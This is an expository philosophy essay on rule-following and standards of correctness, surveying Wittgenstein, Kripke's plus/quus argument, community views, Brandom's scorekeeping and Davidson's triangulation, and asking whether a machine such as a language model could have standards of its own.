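# Can a machine have its own standards of correctness? Error, rule-following and the use of words

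## What is a standard of correctness, and why is it hard to explain?

The problem about language and thought that philosophers call "rule-following" is to explain what makes some uses of a word right and others wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a speaker who means blue by "blue" applies the word correctly to an American postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. The difference can hardly lie in how each use seems to her, since people who misapply a word mostly believe they are applying it correctly. A *standard of correctness* is whatever makes some applications of a word right and others wrong, independently of how they seem to the speaker at the time.

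The modern discussion starts from two books, *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) by the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Neither book is about language models, the computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, but people now say every day that such a program has got something wrong. It is hard to judge whether the program is wrong by a standard of its own or only by ours without some idea of where anyone's standard comes from.

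### The pupil and the diarist

In §185 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher has trained a pupil to write out number series on orders of the form "+n" and has tested him up to 1000. She now asks him to continue "+2" past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she protests and points to how the series began, he replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he accepts them all. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000".

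We can't explain why the pupil is wrong just by saying that the teacher meant him to write 1002. She may have had that step in mind, but she did not also have in mind the steps from 1866 to 1868, from 100034 to 100036, and so on without end. She will say that she meant something general, that he should always write the next number but one, and that all the steps follow from this. Wittgenstein answers (§186) that the teacher and pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence at any given stage. Explaining further gives the pupil more words to interpret in his own way.

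This leads to the paradox of §201. If any action can be interpreted as following a rule, it can also be interpreted as breaking it, and talk of following or breaking the rule no longer makes sense. Wittgenstein blames the assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which shows in what people call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. He adds in §202 that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it.

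The pupil has a teacher who can correct him, but the diarist Wittgenstein imagines in §258 has no one. She wants to record each time a certain sensation recurs. She can't define the sensation in words, so she concentrates on it and writes "S" in her calendar, hoping to fix the connection between the two for the future. Some days later she feels something and writes "S" again. The sign is right if she has remembered the connection correctly, but all she has to go on is her impression that this is the same sensation. Whatever seems right to her will be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here.

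The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that a private language, in Wittgenstein's sense, is one that others necessarily cannot understand, because its words refer to what only the speaker can know. A diary in a personal code would not be an example, because a reader could in principle decipher it.

Wittgenstein argues in §265 that she cannot confirm one memory by checking it against another. A traveller who is unsure of a departure time can check it by remembering the page of the timetable, but only because the remembered page can itself be accurate or inaccurate. Without that, she is like a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. In §270 he supposes that she uses an instrument to discover that her blood pressure rises whenever she has the sensation, which makes "S" a useful sign. If she regularly misidentified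 the sensation, her predictions about her blood pressure would be just as good, so the supposed mistake would make no difference.

Every reading of this argument is controversial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and much depends on whether the diarist's problem is that she is alone or that she is writing about a sensation. A modest point holds either way. According to *How the Radically Interpreted Make Mistakes* (1994), without a standard for "S", no use of the sign is correct or incorrect, so error with it is impossible. This does not make the diarist infallible, because she cannot use the sign correctly either.

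### Plus and quus

Kripke found a sceptical argument in these passages and, without endorsing it, developed it with an example from arithmetic. In the example, a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary, because anyone has done only finitely many sums, so there is always some size they have not reached.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she says "125".

Her answer is correct in two senses, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* separates. In the arithmetical sense, 125 is the sum of the two numbers, and nobody disputes this. In the metalinguistic sense, "125" is the right thing to say given what she means by "+". The sceptic attacks only here. He suggests that by "+" she has always meant another function, *quus*, which Kripke defines as follows:

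$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has done so far fits quus as well as it fits addition. She answered 12 + 10 with "22" and 55 + 55 with "110", and quus gives the same results because the numbers being added are all below 57. The sum 68 + 57 is her first on which the two functions differ, because addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. So if she meant quus, she ought to say "5" in order to *go on as before*, that is, to apply the sign to a new case in accordance with what she has meant by it so far.

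Kripke admits that the suggestion is mad, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. Her past answers do not, since they would be the same on both hypotheses. She also cannot appeal to an instruction she gave herself about this sum. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's remark that, by hypothesis, she gave herself no such instruction, only a finite number of examples. She may protest that she never worked from examples alone and had a general procedure, such as counting out one number and then counting on by the other. But she has also counted only so far, so the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". This is the same difficulty the teacher had with "the next number but one".

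Having practised on larger numbers would not help her. For any limit N above everything she has ever added, there is a function that agrees with addition below N and gives 5 from there on, and any other number would do in place of 5. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which covers any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair found there. If someone has never thought about tables at the Eiffel Tower, their past uses of "table" fit both meanings.

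The sceptic asks about the past only because he and the woman need some words in common to have the conversation. But if no fact settled what she meant yesterday, no fact settles what she means today, and the same is true of every word of every speaker.

Kripke's sceptic claims that there is no fact about whether she meant plus or quus. He grants her a perfect memory and full access to everything in her mind and behaviour, and argues that even an omniscient being who surveyed all of it would find nothing that made plus the thing she meant. This goes further than the worry that one might be dreaming, which accepts that one is either awake or asleep and doubts only whether anyone can establish which. It also explains why an appeal to simplicity does not answer him. Addition is the simpler hypothesis, but simplicity is a reason for preferring one account of the facts to another, and the sceptic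 is asking what fact either account describes.

Hannah Ginsborg, a philosopher at Berkeley, disagrees with this usual reading. She objects that a failure to justify a belief does not show that no fact corresponds to it. She thinks the argument first shows that the woman does not know that "125" accords with her earlier uses, and then adds that nobody means anything by a sign without such knowledge. Miller defends the usual reading in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, and the passages he quotes from Kripke are hard to read any other way, since Kripke calls the omniscient being "merely a dramatic device". On both readings, the argument concludes that the woman means nothing by "+", and better evidence about her would not help because the sceptic has already granted her all of it.

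### What an answer has to do

Kripke sets two explicit conditions on an answer. It must say what fact makes it true that she means plus and not quus, and it must show how she is justified in saying "125". When he applies these conditions to particular proposals, he in effect makes three demands.

Whatever makes it true that she means addition must determine one correct result for each of infinitely many pairs of numbers. For 68 and 57 that result is 125, but there must also be one for numbers too long for anyone to read out in a lifetime.

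An explanation of a standard of correctness has to leave room for error. People who mean addition by "+" sometimes forget to carry a digit, and their answers are then wrong because addition is what they mean. If someone's answers defined what "+" requires, she could never make a mistake, and she would be in the same position as the diarist. *How the Radically Interpreted Make Mistakes* cites a deliberately crude theory from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that has this problem. On this theory, a mental state is about whatever causes it, so if a cow at dusk causes the thought "horse", then "horse" covers cows at dusk and the thought was true.

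The answer must also bear on what she *ought* to say. To say that she means addition is not just to predict that she will answer "125". In Kripke's words, the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive". Philosophers disagree about how much this requires. Nearly everyone accepts the minimum, that if "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to everything else. Some also hold that meaning something by a word creates a defeasible obligation not to apply it incorrectly. Others, including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a reading on which what she means should guide her, as something she can act on and cite as her reason, so that "125" is not a blind guess. A standard of correctness, as defined above, requires only the minimum, so failing the guidance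 test does not show that a speaker or a machine lacks one.

### Mistakes and things that look like them

Suppose that the answer to 68 + 57 comes out as "5". From outside, several quite different things could have happened.

A tired bookkeeper who means addition, gets 125 and copies out only the last digit has made a mistake, because her answer is wrong by the standard in force when she wrote it. If she decided this morning to use "+" for quus, she has changed her meaning, and "5" is right today though it would have been wrong yesterday. An adding machine that prints 5 because a wheel has slipped has malfunctioned, because it has departed from what somebody designed it to do, whether or not anything in the machine can detect this. (*Malfunction* also covers departures from what natural selection favoured a device for, as when a heart beats irregularly.) A woman who learned "+" as a sign for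 quus and has always used it that way merely differs from her neighbours, and her "5" is correct and consistent with her past use.

The printed figure is the same each time, so we cannot use it to tell these cases apart. A longer record helps a good deal. Miller observes that if someone confidently answers "5" to every sum above some threshold, with no special explanation, people will conclude that she did not mean addition in the first place, and they would say the same of a confident "1004". A single "5" from a tired bookkeeper supports no such conclusion. But a use of a word stands out as a mistake only against a background of fairly regular use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who applies "table" to tables now, to chairs a minute later, and then to apples, lions and the sky. It would be odd to say she had made a long run of mistakes about tables, because it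 is no longer clear that she means anything by the word.

But a record is evidence, and Kripke asks what it is evidence of. Calling the bookkeeper's "5" a slip already assumes that addition was the standard for her answer. The same problem arises with machines. In §193 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarks that people treat a machine's future movements as though they were already in it, and forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt. They are using the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol for one particular way of moving, though the actual machine can move in other ways. When a part bends, the resulting movement is also something the machine actually does, so a list of its actual movements does not single out one of them as the fault.

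A standard is a system's *own* if facts about the system make it the standard, and *borrowed* if it applies only because designers or users hold the system to it. These facts may include the system's history and its dealings with others, so a standard can be someone's own even if everyone she knows shares it. If the adding machine's "5" is wrong only because its owner wanted sums, the standard is borrowed.

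Having a standard is also different from *holding oneself to it*. Two children who both mean addition by "+" write "115" under 68 + 57. One hands in the paper, while the other looks again, sees that she forgot to carry, and corrects the answer. Both answers were wrong by the child's own standard, but only the second child distinguished her incorrect use from a correct one and responded to the difference. Correcting mistakes is not enough to count as holding oneself to a standard, because a child who changes her answer whenever the teacher frowns will get rid of many wrong answers, but also of some right ones if the teacher frowns at those.

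### The candidate answers

Verheggen judges that the issues Kripke raised remain as unresolved as when he introduced them. The main proposals are these.

- On the *community view*, a use is correct or incorrect only by comparison with how a community uses the word; Kripke's own solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, belongs here.
- The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that a speaker needs interaction with at least one other speaker, though not conformity to a community's usage.
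- Dispositionalists look to the speaker's own *dispositions*, her tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise, and Kripke directed his longest criticism at them.
- Others, such as Ruth Millikan, appeal to a history of selection, and a related view appeals to design, so that the standard comes from what a capacity or device is for.
- James Shaw, in a reply that he draws from Wittgenstein, says that the woman meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the sums that she and other people have got right.
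- Non-reductionists hold that her meaning addition is a fact in its own right, which no description in other terms will explain.

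## Can agreement with a community make a use correct?

Kripke offers a "sceptical" solution to the paradox on Wittgenstein's behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a "straight" solution names a fact that makes it true that the woman meant plus, while a "sceptical" solution concedes that there is no such fact but defends the ordinary practice of saying what people mean. Kripke compares his solution with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's account of causation. Crispin Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, describes Hume as holding that people who call one thing the cause of another are expressing an attitude to a regularity they have observed, not reporting a further fact.

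### What a community may say about its members

Kripke asks when people may assert "Jones means addition by '+'" and what use such sentences are to them, rather than what would make the sentence true. He says they may assert it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and when his wrong answers look like slips in a procedure they recognise. So an unexplained answer of "5" to 68 + 57 counts against saying that Jones means addition, while a slip such as "115" does not.

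The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Kripke's example of a grocer. A customer gives him a slip marked "five red apples", and he counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. This kind of trade works only between people who count alike, so it is useful for a community to be able to say who does.

A child learning the word "table" has to pass the same sort of test. In Kripke's description, adults say that she has mastered the word once she says "table" when they see a table nearby and does not say it otherwise. She says it because she feels inclined to, and the adults also rely only on their own inclinations. But theirs can differ from hers, so if she calls a stool a table, they will correct her, however sure she was. If she grew up to call the chairs at the Eiffel Tower tables, they would stop saying that she meant table by the word, even if they had never thought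 of "tabair" before.

Kripke reverses the usual view that Jones answers "125" to 47 + 78 because he means addition. According to Wright, Kripke takes the sentence "if Jones means addition, he will answer '125' to 47 + 78" to express a test for membership of the community of people who use "+".

If Robinson Crusoe has lived alone on his island since birth, and applies "green" to whatever he feels confident is green, he has nobody to test him and seems to be in the diarist's position. Kripke allows that Crusoe can be said to follow rules, but says that if we think of him that way, we are taking him into our community and applying to him the tests we apply to each other. Kripke denies that anyone follows a rule when "considered in isolation", and this applies to a Londoner whose neighbours we ignore as much as to a man on an island.

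Under Kripke's sceptical solution, no fact about a person could make a standard her own rather than borrowed. Jones's answer "5" is wrong because other people hold him to addition. We would likewise say that an adding machine's "5" is wrong because its owner wanted sums. If Kripke is right, Jones, oddly, doesn't have a standard of his own any more than the machine does. At most, they differ in that people admit Jones to the community but only use the machine.

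Kripke explicitly rejects the claim that 68 + 57 is 125 because most people say so. The sum is a matter of arithmetic. On the majority theory, the function we mean by "plus" is whichever one yields the answers nearly everyone would give. This is a theory of what makes it true that we mean addition, and Kripke denies that anything makes this true. He adds that it would be a dispositional theory with the community in place of the individual, and open to some of the same criticisms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes close to the majority theory when it says that "green" applies to an object if and only if other people are inclined to apply it. Kripke, by contrast, is describing when people may *say* that Crusoe has used the word correctly.

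### Agreement and sunflowers

All of this depends on agreement, and the American philosopher Warren Goldfarb asked how we are supposed to recognise it. If we can't tell when a speaker is going on in the same way, how can we tell when her replies are relevantly like somebody else's? Davidson reports Goldfarb's question in *Externalisms*.

Suppose the sceptic invents a relation called "quagreement". When both numbers in a sum are below 57, two answers quagree if they are the same. For all other sums, they quagree if one is the correct total and the other is "5". If nobody has compared answers to those other sums, everyone who has found agreement has also found quagreement. The sceptic can then ask which of the two they were checking for.

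Kripke can answer that people don't need a fact about agreement any more than they need one about addition. They are inclined to count "125" and "125" as the same answer and "5" as a different one, and he takes it as a brute fact that their inclinations match. This reply is fair if he is only describing what people do.

Wright doubts that Kripke can stop there. Kripke makes claims about the conditions under which people assert "Jones means addition", but the sceptic's argument about "+" applies to this sentence too. By that reasoning, there is no truth about which conditions anyone associated with the sentence yesterday.

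Wright also argues that Kripke's conclusion undermines more than talk about meaning. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means and on how things are. If there is no fact about what "snow is white" means, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about whether it is true. The same applies to the sentences in which Kripke states his conclusion.

George Wilson avoids this result by reading Kripke differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he takes the argument to refute only one conception of facts about meaning, on which speakers first single out a property and then attach a word to it. There can still be facts about what people mean, but people settle them over time by using their words. Critics reply that the sceptic can attack these facts as well.

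Davidson considers another defence of Kripke, that perhaps we should take similarity for granted, since the problem was to say what makes some responses correct, not which ones are alike. On this defence, a single speaker only has one disposition or another, but once there are other speakers, being correct can consist in responding as most of them do. Davidson answers with the example of a field of sunflowers that all turn together to face the sun. They follow no rule, because they have no concepts to misapply, and adding more creatures with the same dispositions does not change this.

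The sunflower comparison is not quite fair to Kripke's community, because his adults do more than say "table" in unison with the child. They accept some of what she says, correct the rest, and decide whether to rely on her, whereas a sunflower does nothing about a neighbour that faces the wrong way. But Davidson's question, "What makes their behavior my norm?", also applies to communities that correct their members. Other people can punish a speaker who doesn't conform, but fear of punishment alone can only teach her that they dislike what she does. She would be like the child who changes her answer whenever the teacher frowns.

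One might reply that Davidson is asking for too much, because a standard of correctness in the minimal sense does not have to give anyone a reason to conform. The philosopher Paul Horwich replies in roughly this way. He holds that a speaker means by a word whatever it means in her community, and that facts about the community's use are not themselves normative. In his view, the "ought" comes from general principles, such as that people ought to believe what is true.

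I don't think this meets the whole of Davidson's difficulty, part of which comes before any question about reasons.

Davidson imagines a fake cow standing among real ones. The crowd stops muttering "Cow" in front of it, but one individual carries on. That individual's disposition now differs from the crowd's, but so far it is only less common. Davidson says that such a case makes room for error without explaining it. He thinks an explanation requires the creatures to be at least aware of each other's reactions, and his own account, triangulation, starts from that awareness. He keeps one part of Kripke's view, that the concept of error doesn't apply without social interaction.

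### Can everyone be wrong?

If everyone in a community mistakes a plywood cow for a real one, they all agree. Kripke leaves some room for error here, because a community can agree on an answer and later correct it, as when somebody walks up to the cow and finds that it is plywood. He is less comfortable with the idea that a community might always be wrong and never find out. In a footnote, he says that this doubt is hard even to formulate within Wittgenstein's framework, because it seems to concern a fact and, on that framework, there is no such fact.

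The British philosopher Simon Blackburn argues that the community is then no better off than Crusoe. Whatever seemed right to Crusoe was right, and now whatever seems right to the community is right. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he makes the same point about arithmetic. All the dispositions of all the members are still finite, so they fit some function that departs from addition beyond the sums anyone could do. (Blackburn also thinks that Crusoe could interact with his own past self, which would make other people unnecessary.)

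How much this matters depends on the word. If everyone who uses a piece of slang starts applying it to something new, its meaning has probably changed, and it would be odd to insist that they are all mistaken. "Cow" is different, because the plywood was plywood before anyone walked up to it. Similarly, a long sum in which everyone forgot to carry a digit is wrong even if nobody looks at it again. Kripke allows no facts about what the community meant, so on his account we can't explain its mistake by saying that it meant cow all along and was wrong by that standard.

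Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following without Reasons*, complains that the label "the rule-following considerations" encourages people to run distinct issues together. Kripke asks which rule a word expresses, plus or quus. Wright's "constitutive question" is what makes a rule, once someone has grasped it, require one step and not another. Someone could hold that the community settles the first question and arithmetic settles the second. We would then mean addition because of how we all use "+", and addition would give 125 whatever we said, so everyone could get a particular sum wrong. But the sceptic will still ask how our use picked out addition.

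### From agreement to practice

Wright had defended a communal account of his own in a 1980 book on Wittgenstein's philosophy of mathematics. On this account, members of a community can distinguish correct from incorrect uses by checking them against what the community would agree on. Wright calls this a "thinner" notion of correctness. On the thicker notion, the meaning of a statement settles whether it is true even if nobody ever investigates. He thinks neither a community nor a solitary speaker can claim this thicker kind of correctness.

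Wright therefore accepts that his account leaves no room for communal error. One member can be out of step with the community, but there is no standard that the community as a whole could fail to meet. He can answer the sunflower example, because sunflowers don't assess anything, but Goldfarb's question remains, because somebody still has to judge whether today's assessment is consistent with yesterday's.

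In the 1984 paper Wright also argues that the sceptic gave us no good reason to turn to the community. The sceptic requires the woman to derive what she meant from other kinds of facts. Wright applies the same rule to a man who says that he saw rain yesterday. The man may cite damp ground, newspaper records and what he now seems to remember, but he may not claim simply to remember seeing it. The evidence he has left does not prove that he saw rain, so by the sceptic's reasoning nobody has ever perceived anything.

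Wright suggests that people know what they mean in the way they know what they intend, without inferring it, and that an intention can be perfectly general. A landowner's intention to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land covers trespassers he has never thought about. Wright does not claim to explain how this is possible, and he admits that the ordinary notion of intention might be incoherent. But he finds no reason in the sceptical argument to doubt that notion. If it is sound, the woman did not need her neighbours to settle what she meant by "+".

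John McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, objects that Wright's communal notion of correctness loses objectivity. If using "yellow" correctly only means agreeing with how other people use it, then once everyone agrees, there is no further question whether the thing is yellow. McDowell calls this a kind of idealism and points out that it affects much more than mathematics. Marie McGinn's *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* restates his argument that we ordinarily think the pattern of a concept's application does not depend on our ratifying it, and that if we give this up, we also lose the idea that anyone means anything.

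McDowell accepts Wittgenstein's own diagnosis that the paradox comes from treating all understanding as interpretation, so he thinks no sceptical solution is necessary. He replaces interpretation with training in a custom. A walker turns right at a signpost because other people trained her to. They not only caused her to turn one way when she sees a post of a certain shape, but also introduced her to the custom of going by signposts, and a custom is already something a person can follow or go against.

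McDowell's account escapes all three objections. He does not try to build meaning out of matching noises, so he does not have to answer Goldfarb's question about which noises match. The account does not extend to sunflowers, because they have no customs. And since the custom is to call things yellow when they *are* yellow, the whole community can get a case wrong. But Davidson's question of how other people's behaviour could become a norm remains unanswered, because McDowell describes a community in which it already is one. McGinn also takes seriously the objection that McDowell has brought back a version of platonism, the view that the correct steps are somehow there in advance of anything people do. Finally, the account is hard to apply to a doubtful case, because a newcomer who merely imitated the other walkers would turn right at the same signposts as someone following the custom.

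In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom describes in more detail how the members of a practice treat one another. He agrees that regular behaviour alone does not supply a norm, since any finite stretch of it fits many regularities. He also distrusts talk of "the community" assessing a use, because particular people do the assessing. On his account, someone who says "That's a table" takes on a commitment. Others can ask what entitles her to it and hold her to what follows from it, for instance that the thing is a piece of furniture. Each person keeps score of what the others are committed and entitled to. A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things may agree with us very reliably, but it has committed itself to nothing, because it does not treat anything as following from its squawk or counting against it.

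Brandom can therefore say what the sunflowers lack, and he can allow for communal error. If someone says "That's a cow" in front of the plywood, a person who knows about the plywood will count her as committed to something false, though she may not realise it. A person can also distinguish what a whole community, including her own, takes to be correct from what is correct, and no verdict is final, even one that everyone shares. But because each person draws this distinction from her own point of view, it is less clear whether this explains how a whole community could be wrong or only how its members can make sense of the idea.

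Goldfarb's question is harder for Brandom. People can keep score incorrectly, so scorekeeping must itself have standards of correctness, and Brandom accepts that he has to use normative words at every stage of the explanation. Like McDowell, he does not derive norms from anything simpler. But he describes the practice in enough detail that one could look for it in a particular speaker, or even in a language model, by checking whether the speaker or model gives reasons when asked, withdraws claims it cannot support and challenges the claims of others. Two participants are enough, provided that each can hold the other to what they have said.

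## Why did Davidson think that error requires a second person?

Davidson thought that error requires a second person, but not that a speaker needs a community to check her words. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, a collection of his essays, Davidson (2001) imagines a world with only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English. They could come to understand each other even if their vocal cords differed so much that neither could make the other's sounds. Each only has to give the other something intelligible as a language. Davidson's mother kept a record of the language he spoke at the age of three. Nobody else in the family spoke it, but she claimed that she and he understood each other.

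Davidson named another essay after Mrs Malaprop's line in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* about "a nice derangement of epitaphs". She means a nice arrangement of epithets, and the audience understands her. By the community's standard, she has misused two words. But on Davidson's view, as Ludwig explains in *Davidson and Wittgenstein*, communication requires only that speaker and hearer give the speaker's words the same meaning on that occasion. Davidson came to this view gradually. In lectures in 1970, he still held that a language's conventions determine when its sentences are true.

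Davidson did require that a speaker has interacted with at least one other creature. If the two respond differently to the same thing, his account gives no way to tell which of them is wrong. In *Externalisms*, he writes that the aim is not to identify the norm but "to make sense of there being a norm", that is, to explain how it is possible to get something wrong at all. He tried several arguments over some twenty years, and they serve different purposes.

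### The coin in the pocket

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson asks what a creature needs in order to have beliefs. He takes an example from Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple, and the dog barks at the oak. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson replies that the oak is also the oldest tree nearby. Believing that the cat went up the oak is different from believing that it went up the oldest tree, but it hardly makes sense to ask whether the dog believes the second as well. To have a belief about a tree, a creature also seems to need many others, for instance that trees grow and have leaves or needles. Davidson admits that this shows only that there probably can't be much thought without language.

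Davidson therefore also argues that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires having language.

For the first step, suppose someone believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. A simpler creature might be startled, and its state might change. To be *surprised*, he has to notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He must therefore come to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson holds that having any single belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have such a stock without being open to surprises of this kind. Someone who can be surprised about the coin also understands that whether it is there does not depend on what he believes. He has the *concept of objectivity*, the understanding that things may not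 be as one believes them to be.

Davidson in effect denies that a creature could have a standard for its beliefs without at least being able to hold itself to that standard. His view implies that a creature that could never discover it was wrong would have no beliefs.

Davidson considers how surprise would show itself by discussing Donald Weiss's story about Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur heats a piece of metal and twice fails to hammer it out. He paces about, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss concludes that Arthur has been reflecting on his own beliefs. Davidson complains that Weiss's description assumes this conclusion, but he agrees that surprise is the thing to look for. He thinks a creature can sort colours and shapes, learn, and generalise to new cases without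 grasping the contrast between what it believes and what is true.

Linguistic communication does show a grasp of that contrast. If two people disagree about whether there is a coin in the pocket, they must both be thinking about the same pocket and coin, and each must understand that what the other believes can be false. For the second step, though, Davidson needs to show that communication is the *only* way to acquire the concept of objectivity. He writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this," but adds that he has no idea how else anyone could arrive at the concept.

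Davidson offers an analogy instead of an argument. A man bolted to the ground can tell in which direction an object lies but often not how far away it is. If he is free to move, he can take a second bearing from another spot and use the line between the two spots to work out the distance. Davidson suggests that language forms such a line between two creatures, and that this gives them the idea of a world that is there for both. But the man takes both bearings himself, so the analogy doesn't explain why the second point of view has to belong to somebody else. Davidson later wrote, in the introduction to the 2001 collection, that the essay's considerations are nothing like a proof and rest partly on what we know about creatures like us.

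### Falling short of an intention

"The Second Person", published in English in 1992, starts from Kripke's problem that everything a speaker has said so far fits endlessly many languages, which differ over what she has not yet said. Davidson thinks the problem has a fairly simple answer for the interpreter. The longer we succeed in understanding the speaker as speaking one of these languages, the better our inductive grounds for expecting to keep succeeding.

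But that only tells us what to expect of her, not what would make one of her uses a mistake. Davidson thinks she need not speak as her neighbours do, and that her own intention supplies the "norm" (the quotation marks are his). She intends her listener to take her words in a certain way, and if she does not speak so that he can, she has failed to do what she intended.

An intention also covers new cases, just as Wright's landowner intends to prosecute trespassers he has never thought of. Davidson credits Wright with essentially the same point. A speaker's intention lets us make sense of the idea that she has failed to go on as before, because what she did with a word can differ from what she meant to do with it. She needn't have reflected on the intention or had any special feeling when she formed it.

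People usually have the best chance of being understood if they talk as their listeners do, so they intend to talk that way, and when they don't manage it, they fail in one of their intentions. Davidson thinks this helps explain why so many philosophers have tied a speaker's meaning to what other people mean. He thinks the tie is neither direct nor essential. Mrs Malaprop fails in her intention to speak correctly, but this doesn't affect what she means, because her audience still takes her words as she wants them to.

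Davidson acknowledges a complication in a footnote. Suppose a woman clearly orders tea in a noisy café and the waiter brings her a key. Her intention has failed, but it would be odd to say she misused the word "tea". Davidson says that whether she has given her words their intended meaning depends on such things as whether she had good reason to think her listener would understand. So the test is not simply whether the listener did understand.

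An intention of this kind makes the standard the speaker's own, which Kripke's account could not do for Jones. But she can't intend her listener to take "table" as meaning table unless she can already think about tables, and the sceptic can ask what makes her thought about tables and not about tabairs. Davidson does not claim to have answered this here. He says that the appeal to intention presupposes a social setting but doesn't show that one is necessary. For all it shows, a creature on its own could have some other way to distinguish meaning something from only seeming to. He concludes that he needs an entirely different kind of argument.

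### Where is the stimulus?

The new argument begins with a dog that salivates when it hears a bell and a child who has learned to say "table" when there is a table in front of her. The bell makes the air vibrate, which moves something in the dog's ear and stimulates its nerves. It seems obvious that the dog is responding to the bell, but the dog would salivate just as much if something else stimulated the same nerves in the same way, so we could call the nerve stimulation the stimulus instead. That even seems the better choice, since the bell is further from the response and a causal chain can break at any link.

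According to Davidson, we say the dog is responding to the bell, rather than to activity in its auditory nerve, because of what we find similar. Human beings easily group one ringing of a bell with another, but they have no idea what one pattern of activity in the dog's auditory nerve has in common with the next. The child's case involves three sets of similarities: she finds tables similar, we find tables similar, and we find her utterances of "table" similar. If we draw one line from her to what prompts her response and another from ourselves to what prompts ours, the lines meet at the table. He calls this *triangulation*. A single creature would have no second line, and so, he claims, there would be no answer to the question of what it was responding to, as opposed to an answer we couldn't find out.

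*Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity* (James 2016) connects this argument with a long dispute between Davidson and his mentor, the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine held that a translator should in principle match sentences by the stimulation of speakers' nerve endings, while Davidson matched them by the objects in view. Dagfinn Føllesdal illustrated the difference with an example. A translator who suspects that "gavagai" means rabbit sees a rabbit and asks a man, "Gavagai?" He says no because a tree hides the rabbit from him.

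Quine has no difficulty here, because he can record that the stimulation the man receives from the tree goes with a "no". Davidson has to say that the man is wrong if he wants to keep the translation. He had moved the relevant cause out into the world, where people can miss it or mistake it for something else, so he needed an account of error. James argues that triangulation was his attempt to give one.

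### The lionesses and the gazelle

The fake cow from *Externalisms*, which one individual keeps calling "Cow" after the crowd has stopped, shows what such an account has to explain. Responding to real cows and fakes alike is not wrong in itself, and Davidson points out that there is nothing wrong with a concept that covers both. The difficulty is to explain how somebody could *think that the fake is a cow*, which requires a concept that excludes fakes. Divergence from the crowd only makes error possible, so Davidson builds a second example step by step.

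Suppose an observer watches a lioness stalking a gazelle. When the gazelle turns, she turns to intercept it, so he says that she is attending to the gazelle. He has good evidence for this and could collect more by watching other lionesses hunt. But he picked out the gazelle because it caught *his* attention. Nothing in the example so far determines what she is responding to independently of what he happens to find salient.

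When a second lioness joins the chase, the observer can look for whatever is causing both animals to respond as they do at the same times and places. The gazelle is a cause they share, whereas each has her own retinas and receives different light. The observer no longer has to rely wholly on his own choice of object, and if only one lioness responds on some occasion, he can say that she has erred. Only he can say this, because the lionesses so far have no access to the difference between the cases where their responses match and the cases where they don't.

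When the two lionesses hunt together, each watches the other as well as the gazelle. Each comes to associate the other's movements with the gazelle's, so when her partner swerves, she expects the gazelle to have swerved too. She is usually right, but when she is wrong, she can respond to the mismatch herself. Each lioness also treats two of her partner's movements as the same response, which only the observer did before.

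The responses don't have to be alike. One creature may say "Cow" where the other says "Vache", or one may run where the other cowers. Each only has to react in a regular way and pick up the regularity in the other's reactions.

When their reactions diverge, even the cooperating lionesses can't think that one of them is mistaken rather than merely doing something unusual. Davidson acknowledges that the triangle also doesn't settle which of them has gone wrong, and adds that Kripke's account doesn't settle it either.

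### Verheggen's reconstruction

By this stage Davidson was using triangulation to try to explain both how a creature could acquire the concept of objectivity and how its thoughts could be about one thing in particular. Ludwig treats these as separate lines of argument. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, combines them into one, which she thinks is much stronger than either alone. Her version centres on two problems that Davidson mentioned in a single passage, where he called the cause of a thought "doubly indeterminate", in distance and in width.

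Both problems arise for a Crusoe who has been alone since birth and says "rabbit" whenever a rabbit runs past. The *distance problem* is to determine which link in the causal chain his word is about. Light reflects off the rabbit and strikes his retinas, which send signals to his brain, and he speaks. The chain also runs back beyond the rabbit to its parents and eventually to the Big Bang.

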